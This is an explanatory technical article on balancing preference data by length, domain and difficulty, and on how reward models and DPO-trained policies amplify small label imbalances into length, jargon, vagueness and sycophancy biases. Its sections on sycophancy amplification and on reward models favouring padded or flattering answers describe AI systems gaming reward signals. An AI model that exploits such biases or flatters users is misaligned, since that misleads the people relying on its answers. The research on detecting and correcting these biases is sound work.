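# Balancing preference data by length, domain and difficulty, and what models learn from it

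## What preference data records and what it means to balance it

Preference data is a collection of judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers use it late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate good answers to instructions. Balancing the data means controlling its make-up so that the judgements do not come mostly from one kind of request and the preferred answers do not share an irrelevant trait, such as being longer or containing more bullet points. Otherwise, the model may learn to produce that trait rather than better answers.

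### From a pair to a trained model

The unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Some collections rank three or more responses, but almost all open datasets consist of pairs, according to *Preference Packing* (2026). *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives a short example from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the answers of 17 language models. The prompt is "Please forget all prior prompts. Respond with OK." The chosen response, "OK.", scored 10, and the rejected one, "Sure, I can do that. How can I assist you today?", scored 2.

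Here the shorter answer wins because it does what the prompt asks, but the mark doesn't record that reason. From this pair alone, a model could equally well learn that instructions matter, that short answers are good or that offers of help are bad. It needs other pairs to distinguish between these readings.

The mark also doesn't record how firmly annotators held their judgement. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), has four annotations for every pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, and about 26% of the annotations are ties. To imitate ordinary data collection, *ResponseRank* drew one of the four at random and ignored the ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had three to five annotators grade each pair, kept the three grades that agreed most, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two steps. Each remaining pair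 received the rounded average of its three grades. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the published dataset but were not used for training.

One use of the pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The usual training loss rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores r:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

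The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. Suppose a reward model early in training scores the chosen reply, "OK.", at 0.5 and the longer, rejected reply at 1.5. The reward margin, chosen minus rejected, is −1, so the predicted probability of the recorded outcome is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Once training has raised the margin to +2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

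Preferences depend only on the difference between the rewards of the two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. This matters for balancing because anything that belongs to the prompt is the same for both answers and cancels. The fact that a question is about chemistry therefore cannot by itself predict which answer won, but the length of the answers can.

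Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the policy, the language model that produces the responses. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise the score. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from the start of this training.

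Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best policy for the penalized objective determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. They could therefore write the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

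Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to a response given the prompt, and π₀ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The two models are identical when training starts, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Training on the example raises the probability of "OK." relative to that of the longer reply, and this effect is stronger while the model ranks the two wrongly. With either method, the policy learns from the same preference labels.

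### Attributes of prompts, responses and pairs

Preference data can be balanced only on its attributes, which are the recorded properties of a prompt, a single response or a pair of responses. Domain and language are attributes of the prompt, while length and list formatting are attributes of a single response. The difference in length between the two responses is an attribute of the pair, as are its difficulty and the source of its label. The example pair has an English prompt that tests instruction following, a preferred response of one word, a rejected response of eleven words, and a label from GPT-4. The rejected response is therefore ten words longer.

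Difficulty is the least clearly defined of these, because researchers use the term for different measures. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, had a language model rate each prompt from very easy to very hard. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* instead uses the gap between the two responses' scores, which makes the "OK." pair, with its gap of eight points, one of the easiest in UltraFeedback. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between the responses' implicit rewards, computed from a DPO-trained model and its reference model. *RightDiff* (2026) defines boundary pairs as those that a reward model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. A hard prompt can have an easy pair, such as a sound proof of a difficult theorem and a blank response.

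Attributes such as domain and length are also correlated. In the HelpSteer3-Preference data, the average response is 2,101 characters long in the code subset and 1,157 in the multilingual subset. A developer who raises the share of code therefore also raises the average response length in the training data.

### Balance of shares and balance of labels

"Balancing" covers two operations. Both start by grouping pairs that share a value or range of an attribute into buckets, which statisticians call strata. Balance of shares concerns how much of the training data each bucket supplies. Balance of labels concerns whether, within a bucket, the response with more of some attribute, such as length, is preferred about half the time. For example, an invented dataset of 3,000 pairs has balanced shares but unbalanced labels.

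| Domain | Pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Mathematics | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Code | 1,000 | 650 | 350 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,950 | 1,050 |

A dataset can draw exactly a third of its pairs from each of three domains and still be unbalanced by length. In this example, the rule "the longer response wins" matches 65% of the labels, a share called the length-heuristic accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracies between 56% and 63% for three real datasets. A dataset can also have 2,800 chat pairs and only 200 pairs from all other domains, even though longer and shorter responses win equally often throughout.

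Preference data can be balanced by length overall and still favour longer responses in one domain. If the longer response won 300 times in mathematics and 500 times in code, the table would show 1,500 wins on each side, but a model would still learn from the chat pairs that longer is better. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives a real example. Over the whole dataset, the chosen and rejected responses differ little in length, but the pairs that represent the tastes of AI professors lean clearly towards the longer response.

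The simplest remedy is subsampling, which discards pairs from overrepresented groups. To balance the labels in the table, a developer could drop 400 of the 700 chat pairs that the longer response won, 200 of the corresponding pairs in mathematics and 300 in code. Longer and shorter responses would then win equally often in the remaining 2,100 pairs. But the three domains would no longer have equal shares, with chat supplying 29% of the pairs, mathematics 38% and code 33%.

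Reweighting keeps all pairs and changes their weight in the loss. With a weight of 5/7 for chat pairs that the longer response won and 5/3 for the other chat pairs, each group counts as 500 pairs, and chat still makes up a third of the data by weight. However, any wrong label among the 300 now does more damage. Oversampling repeats pairs from buckets that have few pairs, which has much the same effect and the same drawback.

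Quotas and caps control each bucket's share of the data. A quota fixes how many pairs a bucket must supply, while a cap sets only an upper limit. Djuhera and colleagues used a quality filter to get the effect of a cap when they merged five datasets. They kept pairs whose chosen response scored above the 25th percentile in the four broader datasets and above the 80th in the code dataset, so that code would not take up too much of the mixture.

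Balanced preference data can have unequal shares. Wang and colleagues used stratified sampling to pick their code and multilingual prompts, drawing from each language separately. The resulting proportions follow those of the source. Python makes up 38.2% of the code subset and Rust 1.1%, while Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual subset and Indonesian 2.1%. Stratification guaranteed that languages with small shares were still included.

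Training software often uses a different practice with a similar name, grouping responses of similar length into the same batch so that it wastes less computation padding short responses to the length of the longest. *Preference Packing* also describes a method to make training more efficient. Such techniques change the order or layout in which a model processes the pairs, but not their labels or the share of each kind of pair in the data.

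### Why datasets come out unbalanced

Preference datasets tend to take their prompts from sources that are easy to get. Two common ones are ShareGPT, some 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023, and WildChat, a log of a million later conversations. People mostly ask chatbots for information, so these requests make up a large share of the datasets: 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, by Djuhera and colleagues' count. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning make up only 2 to 6% each. Wang and colleagues compare their own dataset with eight earlier general-purpose ones, only one of which covers more than one language.

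Merging datasets adds another distortion, because some sources contribute far more pairs than others. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of the RLHFlow mixture, a widely used combination of eight sources. UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 pairs, about 43% of the total, while the smallest source supplies 6,926, less than 1%. Part of the reason is that a source with several responses per prompt yields many pairs from each prompt. The sizes also determine whose judgement dominates, since GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while other parts of the mixture rely on Reddit users' votes and paid annotators.

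Human annotators' habits can affect their preference labels. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government website where the public compares chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers and may choose by length, tone or formatting. The speed at which an answer appears may also influence them. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, and preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria that matter for safety. Individual labels can also be plainly odd. In one pair from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), about flavourings for beef patties, the rejected answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the chosen one includes the remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon.

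Annotators' labelling habits may depend partly on who employs them. Wang and colleagues hired one company for their general, science and code subsets and another for the multilingual subset. The first company's annotators mostly gave decisive verdicts, while the second's mostly hedged. This does not prove that the companies trained their staff differently, because the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with answers closer in quality. Written guidelines can tilt labels too. For code, the annotators had to consider whether a response contained enough comments, which favours commented and probably longer programs. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) followed desired attributes and guidelines set for each sample. Its developers credit this procedure with consistency but suspect that it misses minority preferences.

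Other labels involve no annotator. One of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied takes its labels from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and upvotes surely depend on how many people saw an answer as well as on its merit. Another, RLCD, produces its rejected responses by adding an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt, so any side effect of that instruction on style or length is correlated with the label.

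When a language model is the judge, the bias depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with two tests, one that pads an answer without improving it and one that cuts a complete answer short. Three judges favoured the padded version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Anthropic's Claude leaned slightly against it, at −0.12. All four nearly always preferred the complete answer to the truncated one, so the three judges' preferences reflected quality as well as length. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it.

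Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels of four datasets against an independent reward model and found agreement on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The reward model can also be wrong, but the researchers point out that some UltraFeedback labels are arbitrary because both responses received the same score.

Artificial preference pairs can contain cues that reveal which response is preferred. Code-Preference-Pairs matches working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs. According to *RightDiff*, its makers removed comments that gave away the errors. Djuhera and colleagues report that the working versions still include explanations, and that in some pairs the two programs do the same thing and differ only in commentary. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) takes bad answers from a stronger model and good ones from a weaker model, because the pairs would otherwise be too easy for a reward model.

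A length imbalance in preference data is not always a fault. People often prefer detailed answers, which take more space, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. Some users also ask for long answers. The size of the imbalance varies too. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

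*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate quality from length in human preferences. The researchers generated outputs of known relative quality, and the better output was also longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons. Annotators picked the better output 66.9% of the time, but they may have been rewarding its quality, its length or both. In a follow-up, 12 of the annotators made 300 more judgements after the researchers replaced the weaker output with a longer one. This could not isolate a length bias either, because the new text might also contain more useful analysis. If a developer balances such data so that longer responses win exactly half the time, this removes wins earned on quality as well as those due to length.

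## How an imbalance in the data becomes a learned preference

Training turns an imbalance in the labels into a difference in score, and the policy is then optimized to increase that score. A tendency that appears in 60% of the labels can therefore end up in nearly every answer the policy writes.

### How a majority of labels becomes a bonus

Suppose that the longer response wins 60% of the pairs in a dataset and that nothing else distinguishes the winners from the losers. The reward model can then lower its loss only by adding a fixed bonus b to the score of the longer response. The average loss per pair is

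loss(b) = −0.6 log σ(b) − 0.4 log σ(−b)

The slope of this function is σ(b) − 0.6, which is zero at the best-fitting bonus, b = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This bonus lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.693 (the loss for 50/50 predictions) to 0.673, but no other feature of this dataset lowers it at all.

For any other share p of wins, the best-fitting bonus is ln(p/(1 − p)). Singhal and colleagues measured length-heuristic accuracies of 55.7% for WebGPT (a set of human judgements on answers to open-ended questions), 59.6% for the Stack Exchange data and 63.1% for RLCD. If length were the only difference between the responses, these accuracies would give bonuses of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54, respectively.

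Real responses differ in more than length, and the length bonus depends on which of the other differences the reward model can detect. Suppose the correct response always wins and is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A reward model that always detects the correct response can predict every label without a length bonus. If it detects the correct response in only half of the pairs, and the longer response wins 60% of the remaining ones, the best-fitting bonus is again 0.41, because length is the only available clue in those remaining pairs. In this example, detecting correctness more often reduces the number of pairs in which the model relies on length, but it does not shrink the bonus.

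The bonus for extra length can also depend on how long the answer already is. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fitted a curve to the scores of a reward model trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dialogue data. The score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Beyond that the curve flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. Such a reward model favours a medium answer over a short one much more than it favours a very long answer over a long one.

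### How the policy turns the bonus into a rule

A policy trained only to maximize the score in the 60% example would write the longer answer every time, because that answer scores 0.41 points more for every prompt. Writing the shorter one in 40% of cases would lower the policy's average score.

In practice, the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this effect. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model writes a long and a short answer equally often, a bonus of ln 1.5 for the long answer makes it 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as the short one.

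| Penalty weight β | Odds of the long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.04 | about 25,000 to 1 | over 99.9% |

Only a weight of 1 reproduces the 60% in the data. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their PPO training, and *Bias Fitting* used 0.1 with DPO. DPO has the same optimum. Its loss is lowest when β times the difference between the two log-ratios equals 0.41. When β is 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by about 4.1, which again multiplies the odds by 58.

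The result also depends on the reference model. If it writes the long answer only 10% of the time, the same training raises that share to 87% instead of 98%. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best DPO policy can keep favouring the answer that most annotators rejected. With a 60% majority and β at 0.1, this happens only if the reference model favours that answer by more than 58 to 1.

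Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this shift. They are interested in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but the formula holds for any attribute that a response either has or lacks:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the reference model's responses that have the attribute, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those responses, m₀ is the same average among the others, and Z is the average over all responses. In the example where β is 0.1, p is 0.5, m₁ is 58, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 29, so the share rises by 48 percentage points.

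When the reference model almost always or almost never shows the attribute, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero and the share hardly changes. Under a heavy penalty, the direction of the change depends on which group has the higher average score. Under a light penalty, the exponential in the averages gives most weight to the highest scores, so an attribute can spread even though responses with it score lower on average, as long as a few of them score extremely high. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common in their experiments, and that the policy's behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to labels that shift with the state of the raters.

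Best-of-N sampling can produce this amplification without reinforcement learning. It draws N answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. If half of the model's answers are long and longer answers always score higher, the returned answer is short only when all N are short. With eight answers, this happens about once in 256 cases.

Singhal and colleagues observed this lengthening in practice. PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. These increases do not follow the order of the imbalances, since WebGPT has the smallest imbalance but by far the largest increase. This is partly because the Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit. The researchers also suspect that a small set of easy pairs has a disproportionate influence on the reward model, which would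 make the overall imbalance a poor guide to what the model learns.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer higher the closer it came to a target length. The resulting policy won 56% of comparisons with the pre-PPO model on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models standing in for annotators, and they may favour length themselves. But this cannot fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to write more descriptively to produce longer answers.

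### Why the domain of a prompt cancels

Domain cannot earn a bonus in the way that length does, because anything that belongs to the prompt cancels. If the score of a response y to a prompt x is the sum of a part s(x, y), which depends on the response, and a part h(x), which depends on the prompt alone, the predicted probability that A beats B is

σ([s(x, A) + h(x)] − [s(x, B) + h(x)]) = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B))

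A reward model could therefore add 100 points to every answer to a chemistry question and still fit the labels equally well. The policy would not change either, because the extra points multiply the weight of every answer to a given prompt by the same factor, and rescaling the weights into probabilities cancels that factor.

Domain still matters through its share of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the reward model during training. Each pair's contribution is weighted by one minus the predicted probability of its recorded outcome. In a dataset of 2,800 chat pairs and 200 others, all pairs start with a weight of 0.5, so chat supplies 93% of the total. Once the chat pairs reach a reward margin of 2, their weight falls to 0.12 each. If the other pairs still have a margin of zero, chat's share drops to 77%. The balance therefore shifts towards pairs the model has not yet fitted, but a large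 domain supplies most of the gradient for much of the training.

This dominance affects features that do differ between responses. In the invented dataset from the previous section, the longer response wins 70% of the pairs in chat, 60% in mathematics and 65% in code. With equal shares of the three domains, the best single bonus for length is 0.62. If chat supplied 2,800 of the 3,000 pairs and the other two domains 100 each, the bonus would rise to 0.82. The longer response would still win 60% of the mathematics pairs, but the reward model would give it twice the 0.41 bonus that those labels support.

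A large reward model can make its length bonus depend on the prompt, rewarding length more in chat than in mathematics, or even rewarding it in one and penalizing it in the other. This bonus does not cancel when the two responses to a prompt are compared, because its value still differs between them. The model can also learn preferences for other features that vary within a domain. Code answers, for instance, differ in how many comments they contain, so a reward model may learn from the code pairs to prefer comments without giving a bonus for code itself.

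### Losses on single responses

The cancellation requires a loss that compares two responses to the same prompt. Some methods label each response on its own, for example because an application collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for every answer. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, trains a policy on such labels. It assigns each response a value v:

desirable response: v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))
undesirable response: v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

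Here r is the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of the response, λ_D and λ_U are weights, and z₀ is a reference point. Training raises the average value. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate one z₀ for each batch by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. Each response is therefore compared with a shared standard, and a term that depends only on the prompt stays in the formula. They prove that adding such a term to a reward function changes the values if the reference point stays fixed.

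In KTO, however, the policy cannot raise the log-ratio of every answer about cooking, because its probabilities for a prompt must sum to one. It can raise the log-ratios of answers in the training data by lowering those of answers outside it. If users approve of most chat answers and disapprove of most mathematics answers, training may therefore favour features common to the recorded chat answers and suppress features common to the mathematics answers, including features unrelated to the users' verdicts.

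This risk is smaller when developers make KTO data by splitting preference pairs, because each prompt then has one desirable and one undesirable response. Feedback collected from an application may not be balanced in this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times the product of λ_U and the number of undesirable examples. In one test, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples, set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1, and still got a better model than with DPO on the full data. These weights correct the ratio over the whole dataset, so a domain with an unusual ratio would need separate weights.

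A pointwise scorer, which predicts the label or rating of one response at a time, can use the domain directly to make its prediction. If annotators called 80% of chat answers and 50% of mathematics answers good, a scorer with a logistic loss could lower its loss by adding ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to the score of every chat answer. This would not change the order of two answers to the same prompt, but more chat answers would pass if a developer used one threshold to filter answers to different prompts.

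Differences between domains can also bias how a pointwise scorer treats length. Suppose essays are long and rated highly, factual answers are short and rated lower, and length does not affect ratings within either domain. The scorer can still lower its loss by rewarding length, unless it already accounts for the difference by domain. Rewarding length would not lower a pairwise loss, because essays are never compared with factual answers.

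### Measuring reliance on an attribute

Researchers use several measures to test whether labels or scores depend on an attribute. The table lists the measures for length and the value each would take if the score rose in proportion to length.

| Measure | What researchers compute it from | Value for a score based on length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length-heuristic accuracy | The labels of a dataset | None, because no model is involved |
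| Accuracy split by the longer response | Labelled test pairs | 100% if the chosen response is longer, 0% if the rejected one is |
| Correlation within prompts | Scores of several answers to each prompt | +1 |
| Non-length reward gain | Answers before and after training the policy | About 0 |
| Skew | Counterfactual pairs | 100% |
| Miscalibration | Counterfactual pairs with human judgements | Share of pairs in which people prefer the shorter version |

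Length-heuristic accuracy measures how well a length-based shortcut would work on the data, while the other measures concern how much the model uses it. Split accuracy is easy to compute because it needs only an ordinary test set. *Bias Fitting* reports it for two standard reward models. The one based on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the labels on 80.7% of pairs in which the chosen response was longer and 56.9% of pairs in which the rejected response was longer. The one based on Gemma2-9B agreed on 80.9% and 47.6% respectively, so it did worse than chance when the chosen response was shorter.

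Their overall accuracies, 70.1% and 66.4%, don't show these gaps, partly because the chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. A model that stops favoring longer responses may therefore score worse on such a test even if it judges quality better. A gap can also arise without reliance on length. If annotators sometimes reward length, the pairs that the shorter response won may be more closely matched or have noisier labels, which would make them harder for any model.

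Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt, correlated the scores with the lengths within each prompt, and averaged the results over the prompts. The average correlations were 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. Keeping the prompt fixed matters because a pairwise loss doesn't determine the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, so scores from different prompts have no common scale.

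Non-length reward gain measures how much of the policy's improvement remains among answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO into buckets of 20 tokens, computed the gain in score inside each bucket and averaged these gains, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. The average was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 53% on Stack Exchange and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is fragile because the old and new answers hardly overlapped in length. A stronger penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the figure was then 15%.

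None of these measures can separate length from what the extra words contain. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. They estimate information by conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is given the prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer that repeated the same text three times lost to the original, as did long answers full of broad, unrelated details. The judge therefore did not go by length alone, but it could still prefer fluent padding, as three of the four models in *Judging the Judges* did.

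Counterfactual pairs address this problem by changing one attribute and as little else in the response as possible. Skew is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute. The right value for skew is the share of people who choose that version, which may be far from 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of human judges choose different versions. It can be high even when the model and the judges have equal skews. If each chooses the longer version in half of the pairs, but never in the same ones, miscalibration is 100%.

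### Five attributes in counterfactual pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses these two measures to compare models with people on five attributes: length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In one of its jargon examples, a remark that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

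The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an answer to each query, rewrite it to increase one attribute, and then rewrite that version to remove the attribute. Rewriting also makes other changes, such as correcting the phrasing. The researchers therefore compared the two rewrites, which should both contain similar changes, rather than comparing the first rewrite with the original answer.

This method cannot isolate an attribute perfectly. A longer answer must contain extra words, and these may be useful. The paper's example of a vague answer is also organised as a series of headed items, so a model that favours it may be responding to its structure. In the appendix's section on structure, the printed instruction for the second rewrite is for GPT-4o to remove agreeable language rather than lists. This is probably a copying error, since the same text appears under sycophancy, but if the researchers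 used it, the structure pairs do not test structure as intended.

Each attribute had 100 queries. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated queries that express an opinion, such as a question about whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they took 78 human-written questions about research on language processing and generated 22 more. Three people judged every pair. For vagueness, the judges were three of the paper's authors. For the other four attributes, they were paid participants from the United States and Britain.

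The models were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. They preferred the jargon-laden version in 47.5% of pairs, which is slightly less than half but more than twice the human majority's 20.9%. They favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs.

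Structure shows why the reward models' skew should be compared with people's. The reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, their highest skew, but people favoured it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. For sycophancy, the reward models were slightly less skewed than people, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over all five attributes and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, two unrelated sets of choices with these skews would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models matched people's choices no better than chance.

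The language models used as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models differed from the judges on sycophancy, which suggests that some kinds of preference model are more prone to it than others.

The human majority is an uncertain standard. After removing ties and fully split votes, Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement of 85.7% for vagueness, 80.7% for structure, 77.3% for jargon, 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. They count a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so agreement cannot fall below 67%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, although the option to declare a tie lowers that figure somewhat. Some of the measured miscalibration for length and sycophancy may therefore reflect disagreement among people. Agreement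 was highest for vagueness, but those judgements came from researchers who knew what the study was testing.

### Whether the training data caused the preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same tendencies in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response had a list structure, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the responses, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn to add 0.64 to the reward for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

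They also measured how the difference in each attribute between two responses correlated with which response was chosen. On the altered pairs, the correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward model's choices and −0.12 for human choices. In the training sample, the correlation with the labels was positive for structure and jargon. If each attribute counts only as present or absent, the win rates above imply correlations of at most about 0.31 for structure and 0.09 for jargon. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation in the training sample was close to the correlation with human choices on the altered pairs.

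The altered pairs are good evidence that the models respond to the edits, because the researchers made the changes themselves and held the query fixed. They interpret the gap between the correlations as a sign that reward models amplify small tendencies in their training data. The derivation above shows how a policy can do this, but a reward model that fits its labels well should reproduce a tendency at its original strength. It would exaggerate the tendency only if it missed other features that explain the labels, or applied the tendency to responses unlike those in its training data. Both are plausible, since the altered pairs differ in little besides the attribute.

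The pattern across attributes only partly fits this interpretation. Structure has the larger of the two reported imbalances, yet the reward models favoured it no more than people did. Responses with jargon won slightly more than half of the relevant training pairs, but slightly less than half of the altered ones. Length is even harder to explain, because people mostly chose the shorter altered version and the correlation in the training sample was similar. The reward models can hardly have learned from those labels to favour longer responses.

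The preferences could also have come from elsewhere. All four reward models started from language models already trained on large amounts of text, and may have acquired some of their preferences then. The three judges come from other developers and also favour longer and vaguer answers, so the Skywork data cannot be the only source, although the judges' own training data may have similar imbalances. Bharadwaj and colleagues later reduced several of the skews by training the reward models on new counterexamples, which shows that data can change a preference but doesn't establish that the original data created it. A direct test would be to train two reward models from the same starting point on data that differs only in the balance of the attribute.

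## Balancing length by discarding pairs

Singhal and colleagues came close to such a test in 2023. For each of three preference datasets, they trained two reward models from the same starting model, one on the full dataset and one on what remained after they discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. Balancing removed the reward model's preference for length on two of the datasets but lowered its accuracy on all three, and only one balanced dataset led to a policy that beat its unbalanced counterpart.

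Balancing can also overcorrect. If longer responses win because they are better, discarding some of the pairs they won teaches a model to penalize length. Two projects from 2025 used milder methods. One sampled fewer of the pairs that the longer response won, and the other discarded pairs whose responses differed greatly in length.

### Matching each bin with its mirror image

Singhal and colleagues sorted the pairs into bins of 10 tokens by the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They then compared each bin with the one for the opposite difference. For example, they compared the pairs whose chosen response was 20 to 29 tokens longer with those whose chosen response was 20 to 29 tokens shorter. If one bin held more pairs, they discarded pairs from it until the numbers matched.

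Suppose that in 1,000 pairs whose responses differ by 20 to 29 tokens, the longer response won 600 and lost 400. Discarding 200 of the 600, or 20% of the total, leaves 800 pairs, and the longer response wins exactly half of them.

If the longer response wins a fraction p of the pairs, the procedure discards at least a fraction 2p − 1 of them, ignoring pairs of equal length. This formula gives the following minimums for the three datasets, using their length-heuristic accuracies as p.

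| Dataset | Training pairs | Longer response wins | Smallest share to discard | Smallest number to discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 18,000 | 55.7% | 11.4% | about 2,100 |
| Stack Exchange | 100,000 | 59.6% | 19.2% | about 19,200 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 63.1% | 26.2% | about 10,500 |

Balancing can require discarding more pairs than the formula's minimum, because longer responses may win more often in some bins and less often in others. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that differ by about 10 tokens, where the longer response won 400 times, and 1,000 pairs that differ by about 300 tokens, where it won 600 times. Longer and shorter responses win equally often overall, so the formula gives a minimum of zero. But a reward model that added a little to the score for every extra token would still gain more on the large differences than it lost on the small ones. Mirror matching prevents this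 by discarding 200 pairs from each group, a fifth of the data.

After matching, the difference in length no longer predicts the winner, but the lengths themselves still can. Suppose answers of 70 tokens usually beat answers of 50, while answers of 450 tokens usually beat answers of 470. Both kinds of pair differ by 20 tokens, so their imbalances can cancel within a bin. The reward model can still learn to prefer medium-length answers, which would produce a curve similar to the one *Bias Fitting* measured. Matching over the whole dataset can also leave opposite imbalances in different domains, unless the developer matches each domain separately.

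### What the balanced reward models learned

All the reward models in the main experiments started from Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Singhal and colleagues trained each one until its accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two passes through the data. They then measured this accuracy and the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt.

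| Dataset | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, full data | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

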